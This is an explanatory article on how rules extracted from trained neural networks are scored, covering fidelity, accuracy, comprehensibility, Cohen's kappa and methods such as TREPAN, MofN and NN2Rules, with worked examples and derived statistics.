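# Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility: how rules extracted from neural networks are judged

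## What is a rule set extracted from a neural network, and why did it need scoring?

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules that a person can read. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a systematic review of 89 papers, dates the first method to 1988 and records many others from the 1990s. A rule set short enough to read will usually give a different answer from the network on some inputs, while one that follows the network closely can run to hundreds of rules. Anyone who proposed an extraction method therefore had to say how good its rules were, and three scores became common. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network, accuracy is the share on which they give the correct answer, and comprehensibility is how easily a person can read, understand and use them.

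### The network and its weights

Most networks in this literature are classifiers, which assign a case to one of a few classes based on a description of it. One recurring task is to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify sequences of 57 consecutive DNA positions by whether they contained a promoter. Each position holds one of four nucleotides (A, G, T or C), and four input units represent each position, for a total of 228 inputs. They had 106 examples, 53 promoters and 53 non-promoters. The non-promoter labels were inferred from the source of those sequences, a piece of viral DNA that biologists believed held no promoters because it does not bind the enzyme that reads genes. A later, harder version of the task has 468 examples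 with the same 57 positions.

Between the inputs and the output sit hidden units. Every hidden or output unit adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + θ

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the units that feed into this one, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and θ is the bias. A strongly negative bias acts as a threshold that the combined weighted signals must exceed before the unit switches on. Training, usually by backpropagation, gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the known classes of the training examples.

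What the network has learned is then stored in its links and their weights. The promoter network had about 3,000 links. Craven (1996) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, that the number of links is only part of what makes a network hard to understand. The effect of one input can depend on the values of others, so no weight has a fixed meaning on its own. A concept that a biologist would recognise may be spread across many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

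A network's success on its training examples is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones, so researchers keep some examples back as a test set. When examples are scarce, they use cross-validation: they divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the ten results. Towell and Shavlik ran this procedure ten times. With 106 sequences, each part contains only ten or eleven, and one mistake changes its score by nine or ten percentage points, so only the average is worth quoting.

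### Rules, m-of-n rules and trees

Craven works through a network small enough to translate by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and one output that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it completely:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then yes
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then yes

Each condition in the "if" part is an antecedent, so this rule set has three rules and nine antecedents. In the second rule, x1 and x2 contribute 10, x5 is off and subtracts nothing, and neither x3 nor x4 can lower the total, so the output is on regardless of their values. Without "not x5", the rule would not guarantee this, because the sum falls to 6 when x5 is on and x3 is off.

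In principle, a finite set of such rules can reproduce any network with discrete inputs and classes, because there are only finitely many inputs to cover. But the number of possible rules to search grows quickly with the number of features. Each yes/no feature can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be left out, so n features allow 3ⁿ possible "and" rules, or 243 for five features.

An m-of-n rule combines several ordinary rules into one that fires when at least m of its n conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which is equivalent to "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". The three rules above similarly reduce to one that requires x1 and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5}. The rule is a plain "and" when m equals n, and a plain "or" when m is 1. The saving can be large. Towell and Shavlik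 discuss an artificial problem in which an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules of six antecedents each, or a single rule with two m-of-n clauses (at least two, and not at least three). Counting rules does not show whether a person finds that one dense rule easier to understand than 15 plain ones.

A decision tree holds the same kind of knowledge in a different form. An input starts at the root, each internal node applies a test and sends the input down one branch, and the leaf at the end gives the class. Each path from root to leaf can be read as one rule. Craven's example, an invented tree for diagnosing heart disease, first tests the resting electrocardiogram and, for some results, then tests the patient's sex or cholesterol level. Ross Quinlan's C4.5 was the standard program for learning such trees directly from examples,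 without a network, and extraction researchers regularly used it as a baseline.

### Why researchers wanted the rules

C4.5 can learn a readable tree directly from the data. Craven's reason for training a network instead is that, on some problems, networks predict new cases better than the readable alternatives do. Extraction was an attempt to keep that advantage and still produce a model people could read.

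The most common reason for wanting a readable version of a network was to be able to trust it. Craven and Shavlik argue that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions if they are to trust it, and Craven names medical diagnosis as a field where this is especially important. *The truth is in there* (1997), a conference paper on rule extraction, distinguishes two problems. A network gives no explanation of how it reached a particular decision, and it gives no account of everything it has learned. The methods described below mainly address the second problem.

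Another motive was discovery. A network may learn a regularity that nobody had noticed, or discard one that experts believed in, and extracted rules can show this. Towell and Shavlik started with rules from the biological literature that required two binding sites (roughly 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene) and a particular "conformation", meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix. The rules extracted from the trained network no longer included the conformation requirement. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis. Their interpretation has some support, because EITHER, a program that revises rules directly without a neural network, dropped the same requirement.

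Rules are also easier to transfer between learning systems. Towell and Shavlik point out that what one network has learned is hard to pass on to another network and nearly impossible to pass directly to a different kind of learning system.

These motives call for different qualities in a rule set, though all require rules that people can read. Someone who wants to understand or reuse what the network learned needs rules that match the network, while someone who wants a working classifier needs rules that classify correctly. Towell and Shavlik concede that if extraction lost the network's advantage in accuracy, it would be simpler to learn rules by a symbolic method from the start.

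### SUBSET, MofN and TREPAN

SUBSET is Towell and Shavlik's version of the older approach, which Saito and Nakano introduced in 1988. It treats each hidden or output unit as an on/off switch and searches for combinations of incoming links whose combined weight is enough to turn the unit on, whatever the other links carry. Each combination becomes a rule. The number of combinations doubles with every extra link, so every program of this type has to limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of combinations, at a level that produced about 300 rules on each of their DNA tasks. They call SUBSET a "straw man" for their new method but add that nothing better was in print, and both remarks are relevant to any comparison that SUBSET loses.

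MofN, the new method, starts from a network that its authors built out of existing rules, so that each hidden unit begins with a known meaning, such as "the site at minus 35 is present". After training, MofN takes each unit and sorts its incoming links into clusters of similar weight, then gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight. It eliminates clusters that make no difference to whether the unit switches on. Because these changes disturb the network, it next freezes the weights and retrains the biases alone. Finally it writes each unit out as a rule and simplifies the rule where it can. In the authors' worked example a unit has four links of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1; the weak links can never tip the balance, so they drop out, and what remains is "2 of these 3". Two surviving clusters give something less tidy, for instance:

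10.0 < 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z)

MofN can rewrite this weighted sum as three rules: two of the first group; one of the first and two of the second; or all three of the second. If a rewrite would take more than five rules, MofN leaves the sum as it is. Several of the promoter rules stayed in that form, and Towell and Shavlik find them "somewhat murky". The method also assumes that units are nearly always fully on or fully off, and that training hasn't changed what each unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the meanings were usually quite stable.

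TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, ignores the weights altogether. It treats the network as a black box that returns a class for any input. First it relabels the training examples with the network's answers, right or wrong, and then it grows a decision tree to fit those labels. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as the tree deepens, because each split divides them among the branches. TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy all the tests above the current node, filling in the other features at random according to how often their values occur in the training data, and has the network classify them. In the published experiments at least 1,000 cases stood behind every split. The splits themselves can be m-of-n tests. To choose which node to expand next, TREPAN computes

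f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node n and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. The tree therefore grows first where it disagrees with the network on the most cases. A branch stops when its inputs almost certainly belong to a single class, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

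MofN derives its rules from the network's internal parts, so it works only on suitable kinds of network. TREPAN uses only the network's answers, so it can be applied to any classifier. However, a TREPAN tree could match those answers closely, and so score high on fidelity, without resembling anything that happens inside the network.

### The 1995 survey and its four measures

By the mid-1990s there were many methods for extracting rules from neural networks, but no agreed way to compare them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a classification for doing so in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their premise was that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Their classification, later called the ADT taxonomy after their initials, sorts methods along several dimensions, including the quality of the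 extracted rules.

Later accounts differ slightly on the rest. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal workings ("translucency"), whether it works on networks of different designs, rule quality, and the amount of computation required. Duch's teaching notes, *Understanding the data*, list six, with rule quality second and an extra entry for the treatment of linguistic variables. Neither list appears to be ranked. Most of the later surveys that El Mekkaoui and colleagues examined sorted methods mainly by translucency.

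Under rule quality the taxonomy has four measures:

- Accuracy: how often the rules give the correct answer.
- Fidelity: how often the rules give the network's answer.
- Consistency: whether rule sets extracted after different training runs classify unseen cases alike.
- Comprehensibility: how easy the rules are to understand, which in practice meant the number of rules and of antecedents per rule.

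Two years earlier, Towell and Shavlik had used "quality" only for accuracy and fidelity, and had treated comprehensibility separately, as "an ill-defined concept". The survey put all three under one heading and added consistency, which was not among Towell and Shavlik's criteria or the three that Craven and Shavlik used for TREPAN.

In a follow-up, *The truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the taxonomy to forms of explanation other than rules and to more types of network, including recurrent ones, whose connections loop back so that earlier inputs can influence later outputs. The four measures seem to have stayed the same. The paper's abstract mentions no change to them, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who cite both the 1995 and 1998 versions of the taxonomy, list the same four when they outline it. Their own table of definitions adds a fifth, completeness,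 which is the share of input examples that the rules cover.

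## How was fidelity calculated, and what can one percentage hide?

Fidelity and accuracy are both counts of matching answers. They differ only in what the rules' answers have to match. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes X for the test set, h(x) for the correct class of an input x, f_N(x) for the network's answer and f_R(x) for the answer of the extracted rules:

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

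accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

In practice, each probability is the share of test examples on which the two answers differ. If the rules and the network disagree on 12 of 200 test examples, fidelity is 94%. The calculation doesn't use the correct classes, so a researcher can measure fidelity on inputs whose correct class is unknown. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) still defines the fidelity of a small decision tree to a larger classifier as the share of matching predictions.

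Craven gives two reasons for measuring fidelity on test examples. The extraction method has not seen them, so the estimate is unbiased, and they come from the real distribution of cases, so common kinds of input count for more than rare ones. (Whether the score holds for inputs unlike those in the test set is a separate problem.)

### Limits set by the two accuracies

Once the accuracy of the network and the accuracy of the rules are known, fidelity can only fall within a certain range, and the range is sometimes narrow. Take a task with two classes. Let aN be the network's accuracy, aR the accuracy of the rules and F the fidelity, all as fractions. Let b be the share of inputs that both get right and w the share that both get wrong. With two classes there is only one wrong answer to give, so a network and a rule set that are both wrong must agree:

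F = b + w

Adding aN and aR counts the inputs in b twice, so at least one of the two is right on a share aN + aR − b, and both are wrong on the rest:

w = 1 − aN − aR + b

F = 1 − aN − aR + 2b

The share b cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies. It also cannot fall below zero, or below aN + aR − 1, which is the overlap that must exist when the two accuracies add up to more than 1. Putting these extremes into the last equation gives the limits on fidelity:

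|aN + aR − 1| ≤ F ≤ 1 − |aN − aR|

Suppose the network and the rules are each 90% accurate on 100 inputs, so each makes ten mistakes. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on every input and fidelity is 100%. If their mistakes are all on different inputs, they disagree on twenty and fidelity is 80%. Fidelity between two classifiers with 90% accuracy therefore cannot be below 80%, even if the two are unrelated.

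Rules can have high fidelity without reproducing any of the network's mistakes. If the rules are right on every input, aR is 1 and both limits equal aN, so their fidelity to a network that is 95% accurate is 95%.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models and their compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually check a copy by its accuracy. But a model and its copy can both score 75% even if only the original is right on 15% of the questions and only the copy is right on another 15%. Rababah and colleagues prove that if both have 60% accuracy, the share of questions both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

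With three or more classes, the network and the rules can both be wrong and still disagree. The upper limit on fidelity stays the same, but the lower limit becomes aN + aR − 1, or zero if that is negative.

### TREPAN's scores on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The first was to diagnose heart disease from 13 features of 303 patients. The second was to recognise promoters in the harder set of 468 sequences, and the third was to recognise protein-coding DNA, using 20,000 examples with 64 features. The fourth was to predict the party of 435 members of the US House of Representatives from 15 of their votes. They made this last task harder by removing another vote, on freezing physicians' fees.

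They used ten-fold cross-validation for three of the tasks and four-fold for protein coding, where Craven kept sequences from the same or similar genes in the same fold to avoid testing on near-copies of training sequences. For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which both learn trees directly from the data, though ID2-of-3 also allows m-of-n tests. The table gives average test-set results, in percent.

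| Task | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

Craven and Shavlik conclude that the trees are close approximations to their networks. That is fair for heart disease, where the accuracies were consistent with any fidelity from 66.3% to 97.3%, and the measured 94.1% is near the top. For promoters the range was 78.2% to 97.0%, and the measured 85.7% is in the lower half. A flawless promoter classifier would have had a fidelity of 90.6%, almost five points more than the tree TREPAN built to imitate the network.

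The table gives no fidelity for the C4.5 trees, which were built without access to the network, so it doesn't directly show how much fidelity TREPAN gained by querying the network. But on heart disease, a tree with C4.5's accuracy of 71.0% could agree with the network on at most 86.5% of inputs, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's fidelity is within the range possible for a C4.5 tree, which for promoters is 75.0% to 93.8%. The C4.5 trees may well have agreed with the networks less often than TREPAN's trees on those tasks too, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

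### How often did the rules share the network's mistakes?

Someone who wants to know why a network goes wrong needs rules that go wrong in the same places. The equations above make it possible to recover how often this happened, because they can be solved for the share of inputs that both get right:

b = (F − 1 + aN + aR) / 2

Subtracting b from F gives w, the share of cases that both the network and the tree get wrong. Dividing w by the network's error rate, 1 − aN, gives the proportion of the network's mistakes that the tree repeats. This method works only for tasks with two classes, and Craven lists all four tasks as having two.

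For promoters, the tree and the network are both right on b = (0.857 − 1 + 0.906 + 0.876) / 2 = 0.8195 of the inputs, and both wrong on 0.857 − 0.8195 = 0.0375. The network is wrong on 0.094 of the inputs, so the tree repeats about 40% of the network's mistakes. Craven and Shavlik did not publish these proportions. The figures below are calculated from their rounded averages.

| Task | Fidelity | Agreement where the network is right (derived) | Agreement where the network is wrong (derived) |
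|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 95% | 90% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 97% | 83% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90% | 40% |

The trees for the heart-disease and protein-coding networks differ by less than two points in fidelity, but the heart-disease tree repeats nine in ten of its network's mistakes, while the protein-coding tree repeats fewer than six in ten. The protein-coding network is wrong on only 5.9% of inputs, so a tree that repeated none of its mistakes would lose few points of fidelity.

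Rounding in the published averages could move the derived figures by about one percentage point. The small number of mistakes is a bigger source of uncertainty. The promoter networks misclassified about 44 of the 468 sequences, and the trees repeated about 18 of those mistakes. The voting networks misclassified about 34 of 435 members. Only the proportion for protein coding, which is based on nearly 1,200 mistakes, would hardly change if a few cases had gone differently.

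Craven's thesis reports later TREPAN runs with the same network accuracies as the earlier paper. This time TREPAN considered ten times as many cases before each split and could grow trees about twice as large. Fidelity rose on all four tasks. On promoters it rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, and by the same calculation the share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeated rose from 40% to about 59%. On protein coding, fidelity rose from 92.4% to 94.1% but that share stayed at 58%, so all of the gain came from inputs that the network classified correctly. A researcher who looked only at the fidelity scores would have concluded that the new protein-coding trees were a better guide to the network in general, including its errors.

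In the thesis, TREPAN also imitated the combined output of 20 networks that diagnosed faults in local telephone lines, a task with three classes. Accuracy was low, at 65.3% for the networks and 63.3% for the tree, and fidelity was 89.3%. The networks and the tree can both be right on at most 63.3% of the inputs, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 26%, which is about three-quarters of the networks' mistakes. So a fidelity of 89% is strong evidence of shared mistakes when the network is often wrong, but not when it is nearly always right.

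Towell and Shavlik had published this kind of breakdown for SUBSET and MofN three years earlier. Their figures come from the training examples, so they are not directly comparable with TREPAN's.

| Task and method | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
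| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Splice junctions are the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene's message before making a protein. The task has three classes (the start of such a stretch, its end, or neither), so when the network is wrong, the rules can give a different answer that is also wrong. The promoter task has only two classes, so any answer that differs from a wrong one is right. On that task, the MofN rules were correct on nine in ten of the training examples that the network got wrong.

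The figures in the MofN promoter row are inconsistent, because an overall agreement of 99% can't be an average of 0.98 and 0.10. Towell and Shavlik presumably rounded or averaged the overall figure differently from the other two. The three SUBSET promoter figures imply that the networks misclassified roughly 3 to 6% of their training examples. If MofN started from the same networks, its overall agreement should have been nearer 94%. The 99% is therefore unreliable, but agreement on the networks' mistakes is low in all four rows.

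Towell and Shavlik point out the gap between the last two columns. They still judge MofN better at reproducing the network's behaviour, and overall it is, but SUBSET agrees with the network's mistakes more often on both tasks. This is probably partly because SUBSET's rules make more mistakes everywhere and so share more of the network's by chance. On promoters, SUBSET's rules were wrong on 10% of the examples that the network got right and 24% of those it got wrong. For MofN the figures were 2% and 10%. MofN's rules made few mistakes, but these were more strongly concentrated than SUBSET's on examples the network also got wrong.

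### Agreement by chance

Coincidence can also inflate fidelity when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose a network answers "no" to 950 of 1,000 inputs and "yes" to the other 50. The single rule "always no" matches the network on 950 inputs, so its fidelity is 95%. It would also do well on a count of rules and antecedents, because it is one rule with no antecedents. But it doesn't show when the network answers "yes", which is probably what readers of the rules wanted to know.

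A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic devised to compare two people who sort the same items into categories. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated classifiers would reach if each kept its own proportions of "yes" and "no". Here the network outputs "no" 95% of the time and the rule 100% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

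A second rule set answers "yes" to 50 inputs, as the network does, but only 25 of them are the same inputs. It misses 25 of the network's "yes" cases and adds 25 of its own, so its fidelity is again 95%. Its expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, which gives a kappa of about 0.47. The two rule sets have the same fidelity, although the second finds half of the network's "yes" cases and the first finds none.

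In Towell and Shavlik's rule-extraction experiments, the initial rules, taken from the biological literature, classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters. Half of the sequences were promoters, so accuracy was 50% and the failure was obvious. If only one sequence in twenty had been a promoter, the same rules would have scored 95%. The original splice-junction rules classified 61% of examples correctly overall, but identified only 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other. *DeforestVis*, a 2023 paper on imitating complex classifiers with very small trees, similarly warns that overall fidelity may fall short as a measure when the classes are unbalanced or some errors matter more than others.

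Chance agreement also arises from accuracy alone, as the 90% example showed. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to this problem when they compared people with image-recognition networks on the same pictures. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Two unrelated classifiers would then be both right or both wrong on a share

aN × aR + (1 − aN) × (1 − aR)

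of the inputs, and kappa measures how far the observed share exceeds this. In two of their experiments, with line drawings and with pictures whose texture and shape conflicted, consistency between people and networks was close to zero. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people.

With two classes, two classifiers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the method also works on TREPAN's published averages. For promoters, two unrelated classifiers with the accuracies in the table would agree 80.5% of the time. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network 85.7% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.27. Kappa is about 0.44 for protein coding, 0.74 for voting and 0.79 for heart disease, even though the heart disease tree has lower fidelity than the voting tree.

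Kappa also has faults. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it still depends on the two accuracies, and that it is undefined when neither classifier makes a mistake, since the formula then divides by zero. Kappa also cannot be high when the accuracies are far apart. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that for accuracies that differ by d, kappa is at most (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), or about 0.80 for a difference of ten points and 0.45 for thirty. A gap in accuracy does not explain the low promoter figure, because the two accuracies differ by only three points and would have allowed a kappa of about 0.85.

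A kappa of 0.27 also doesn't show where the disagreements are, so it is better reported alongside fidelity than in place of it. For a two-class task, the simplest remedy is to publish four counts: both right, both wrong, only the network right, and only the rules right. Readers can then calculate fidelity, both accuracies and the right-or-wrong kappa. A second table showing how often the network and the rules each answered "yes" and "no" would reveal a rule like "always no".

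Even those counts can hide differences between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured fidelity separately for subgroups and found significant gaps, usually largest in a data set with five racial groups. The gaps remained when the researchers oversampled the less common class, so class imbalance alone does not explain them. An explanation with high average fidelity can therefore match the model's decisions less well for some groups than for others.

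### Do all disagreements matter equally?

Every disagreement between the tree and the network lowers fidelity by the same amount, whether the network's output was nearly tied or strongly favoured one answer. Craven examined this with a network that Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network's inputs include which buttons people have pressed, how long ago they pressed them and where the elevators are. Its output determines whether each elevator stops at the next floor or continues.

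Crites and Barto trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards or penalties that follow its actions. The penalty was based on the squared waiting times of passengers. In each situation, the network estimates one value for stopping and another for continuing. Each value is a forecast of the long-run result if the elevator car takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The car takes the action with the higher value. The difference between the two values shows how much the choice matters according to the network's estimates, which a class label alone does not show.

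Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with passengers travelling only downwards, and saved 16,623 situations and the action it chose in each as training data for TREPAN. TREPAN produced a tree with four internal nodes. In new runs, the tree's fidelity was 89.4% for downward traffic, 90.8% when some passengers also travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic.

On those figures alone, the tree mispredicts about one in ten of the network's decisions. Craven then took a random sample of situations from the downward-traffic test and plotted the network's estimated values for stopping and continuing in each, with agreements and disagreements on separate graphs. The disagreements clustered tightly around the line where the two values are equal. Where the network rated one action clearly better, the tree nearly always chose the same one. Craven suggests that TREPAN might do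 better on a problem like this with three classes: stop, continue, and either.

This result suggests that a fidelity of 90% is better than it sounds, but it has two limitations. The values are the network's own estimates, so passengers might not have waited equally long under the two actions even though the network gave them similar values. Craven also measured agreement in situations that arose while the network was in control. He did not report waiting times with the tree in control, where many small differences might add up.

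A second example in the thesis, a network that predicted changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark, does include a practical outcome. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on the direction of the next day's change only about 80% of the time, and adding nodes after the first barely helped. Craven calls this disappointing. He then calculated the profit and loss from trading on each set of predictions over the 216 test days, with a small charge for every change of position, and the tree's profit-and-loss curve closely followed the network's. His explanation is that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so their direction often flipped between up and down. The tree missed many of those flips but reproduced the larger predicted moves.

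This is one network over one stretch of trading days, so it is weak evidence about trading, but it does show that ranking trees by fidelity can mislead. The exchange-rate tree has lower fidelity than the promoter tree (80% against 85.7%). However, the exchange-rate network was only 61.6% accurate and its tree 60.6%, so chance would produce far less agreement between them than between the promoter network and its tree. Kappa for the exchange-rate tree is nearly 0.6, about twice the promoter figure.

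## Does a fidelity score hold for new inputs and new training runs?

A fidelity of 95% on a test set applies only to one network, one rule set and one collection of inputs. Researchers have claimed three kinds of agreement between rules and network, which differ in the inputs they cover. Sampled agreement is the share of real test cases on which the rules match the network. Queried agreement is the share of matches on artificial inputs, which a program generates from a model of the data and the network then classifies. Proved agreement means the rules have been proved to match the network on every input in a stated region.

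A fidelity score measured on a sample has a margin of error, even when the score is perfect. If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent test cases contain no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Rules that match the network on all of 200 test cases could still disagree with it on about 1.5% of inputs. The 1.5% limit applies only if new inputs come from the same source as the test cases.

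### Agreement on artificial inputs

A network can classify any number of artificial inputs, so researchers need not run short of cases. The value of these inputs depends on how they resemble real ones. Craven considered drawing them uniformly, with every combination of values equally likely, which would suit someone who wants the same fidelity everywhere. He chose to make them resemble the real data instead, because a short tree often cannot match the network everywhere and should match it where cases are likely to occur.

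TREPAN generates artificial cases one feature at a time. For a feature with discrete values, it draws each value as often as it occurs in the training data. For a numerical feature, it centers a bell curve of width 1/√m on each of the m training values and draws from the average of these curves. Because it draws each feature separately, it ignores the connections between them. If half the patients in a data set were men and 4% of all patients were pregnant, about 2% of the artificial patients would be pregnant men. Part of TREPAN's tree would then imitate the network's answers to cases that never arise.

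TREPAN can reduce this problem by re-estimating the frequencies lower in the tree, using only the training examples that reach a given node. For example, below a test for sex, the male branch would no longer produce pregnant patients. These local estimates use fewer examples, so TREPAN adopts them only if a statistical test shows that at least one feature has a different distribution than before.

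Craven tested these choices by removing them one at a time. He used the four tasks in the tables above, the telephone-fault task, and NETtalk, in which a network learns to pronounce English text. He grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes and measured fidelity on real test cases after each new node.

| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity to the network |
|---|---|
| One set of frequencies for the whole tree | Almost none on any task |
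| Artificial inputs drawn uniformly | Considerably lower on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults |
| No artificial inputs | Lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters; similar on protein coding and voting; higher on telephone faults |

The queries usually helped or did no harm, and for protein coding Craven attributes the small difference to the large training sets. The exception was the telephone task. Uniform sampling did worst there because TREPAN refined parts of the tree that real cases seldom reached, but the normal method also did worse than using no queries. Craven attributes this to known dependencies between the task's features, which the feature-by-feature model failed to reproduce. The local estimates were meant to capture such dependencies but evidently didn't solve the problem. A tree fitted to many more of the network's answers therefore agreed with the network less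 often on real cases, so a high score on artificial inputs is reliable only to the extent that the model generating them produces realistic cases.

### Proving agreement for every input

Testing a finite number of inputs cannot prove what a network does over a continuous range, so a proof has to use the weights. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proposed validity interval analysis, which assigns each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. To test a rule of the form "if A, then yes", the method assumes that A holds and that the network nevertheless outputs "no". It then narrows the intervals, working forward from the inputs and backward from the output, using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. If no values satisfy the constraints,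 no input can both satisfy A and produce the output "no", so the rule is proved.

For example, the five-input network from the first section has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its output switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. The rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes" fixes x1 and x2 at 1 and x5 at 0, while x3 and x4 can take any value from 0 to 1. The sum then lies between 10 and 14. A "no" would require a sum of 9 or less, so the rule is proved.

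Now remove the condition on x5, which leaves "if x1 and x2, then yes". The sum can lie anywhere from 6 to 14, so a "no" is no longer ruled out. Working backward from the assumed "no" gives

10 + 4x3 − 4x5 ≤ 9

which requires x5 to be at least 0.25 and x3 to be at most 0.75. Since these inputs are either on or off, x5 must be on and x3 off. That is the exception noted in the first section, so this rule is false.

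In a network with hidden layers, the method can also end without an answer. It keeps a separate interval for each unit and loses some information about how the units vary together, so it may find no contradiction even when a rule is true. Craven considers it perhaps the most general of the methods before TREPAN. It accepts both numerical and discrete features, and requires only that each unit's output be a continuous, monotonic function of its summed input. He objects that Thrun had not combined it with an efficient search for rules worth testing, and that it often produced rules that were too specific. A long list of rules that each cover a tiny region is hard to understand, even if every rule has been proved.

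*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) claims that a complete rule list agrees exactly with the network. The method relies on hidden units called ReLUs, which output zero if their summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise. These units divide the inputs into regions, and within each region the sum that reaches the output unit is a linear function of the inputs. NN2Rules works through the layers, recording each region as a rule with the formula that applies there, until it can determine the network's answer for every region. In the paper's example, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The rules classify red tomatoes of medium or big size as ripe and all others as unripe. Working through the network's equations for each of the six possible tomatoes confirms the rules.

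NN2Rules requires a network with two output classes and inputs that each take one of a fixed list of values, so numerical features must first be divided into ranges. Lal and Mithal also allow sigmoid hidden units, described in the first section, but NN2Rules approximates these as on/off switches. The claim of exact agreement is therefore secure only for ReLU units.

Exact agreement also takes many rules. Lal and Mithal applied NN2Rules to networks with two hidden layers of six and three units on four tasks. They also made shorter lists by keeping only the rules that at least one training example satisfied. The table counts rules for the "yes" class. The full lists have a fidelity of 100% by construction, so the last two columns give agreement on test cases only for the short lists.

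| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For nursery admission, dropping 38 of the 280 rules lowered fidelity by only 1.5 points, but the shorter list missed nearly half of the network's mistakes. Judging by the published proportions, there were probably only about 32 mistakes on that task and 13 on the car task, so the last column is imprecise for both. Still, the network plausibly errs most in regions without training examples, and the shortening removed exactly the rules for those regions.

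With so few possible inputs, a computer could also compare any rule set, including a TREPAN tree, with the network on every input. This would give the exact share of possible inputs on which they agree, without a special extraction method, though unrealistic inputs would count as much as common ones. A method such as NN2Rules is more valuable when there are too many inputs to list, but its rule lists may then become too long to read.

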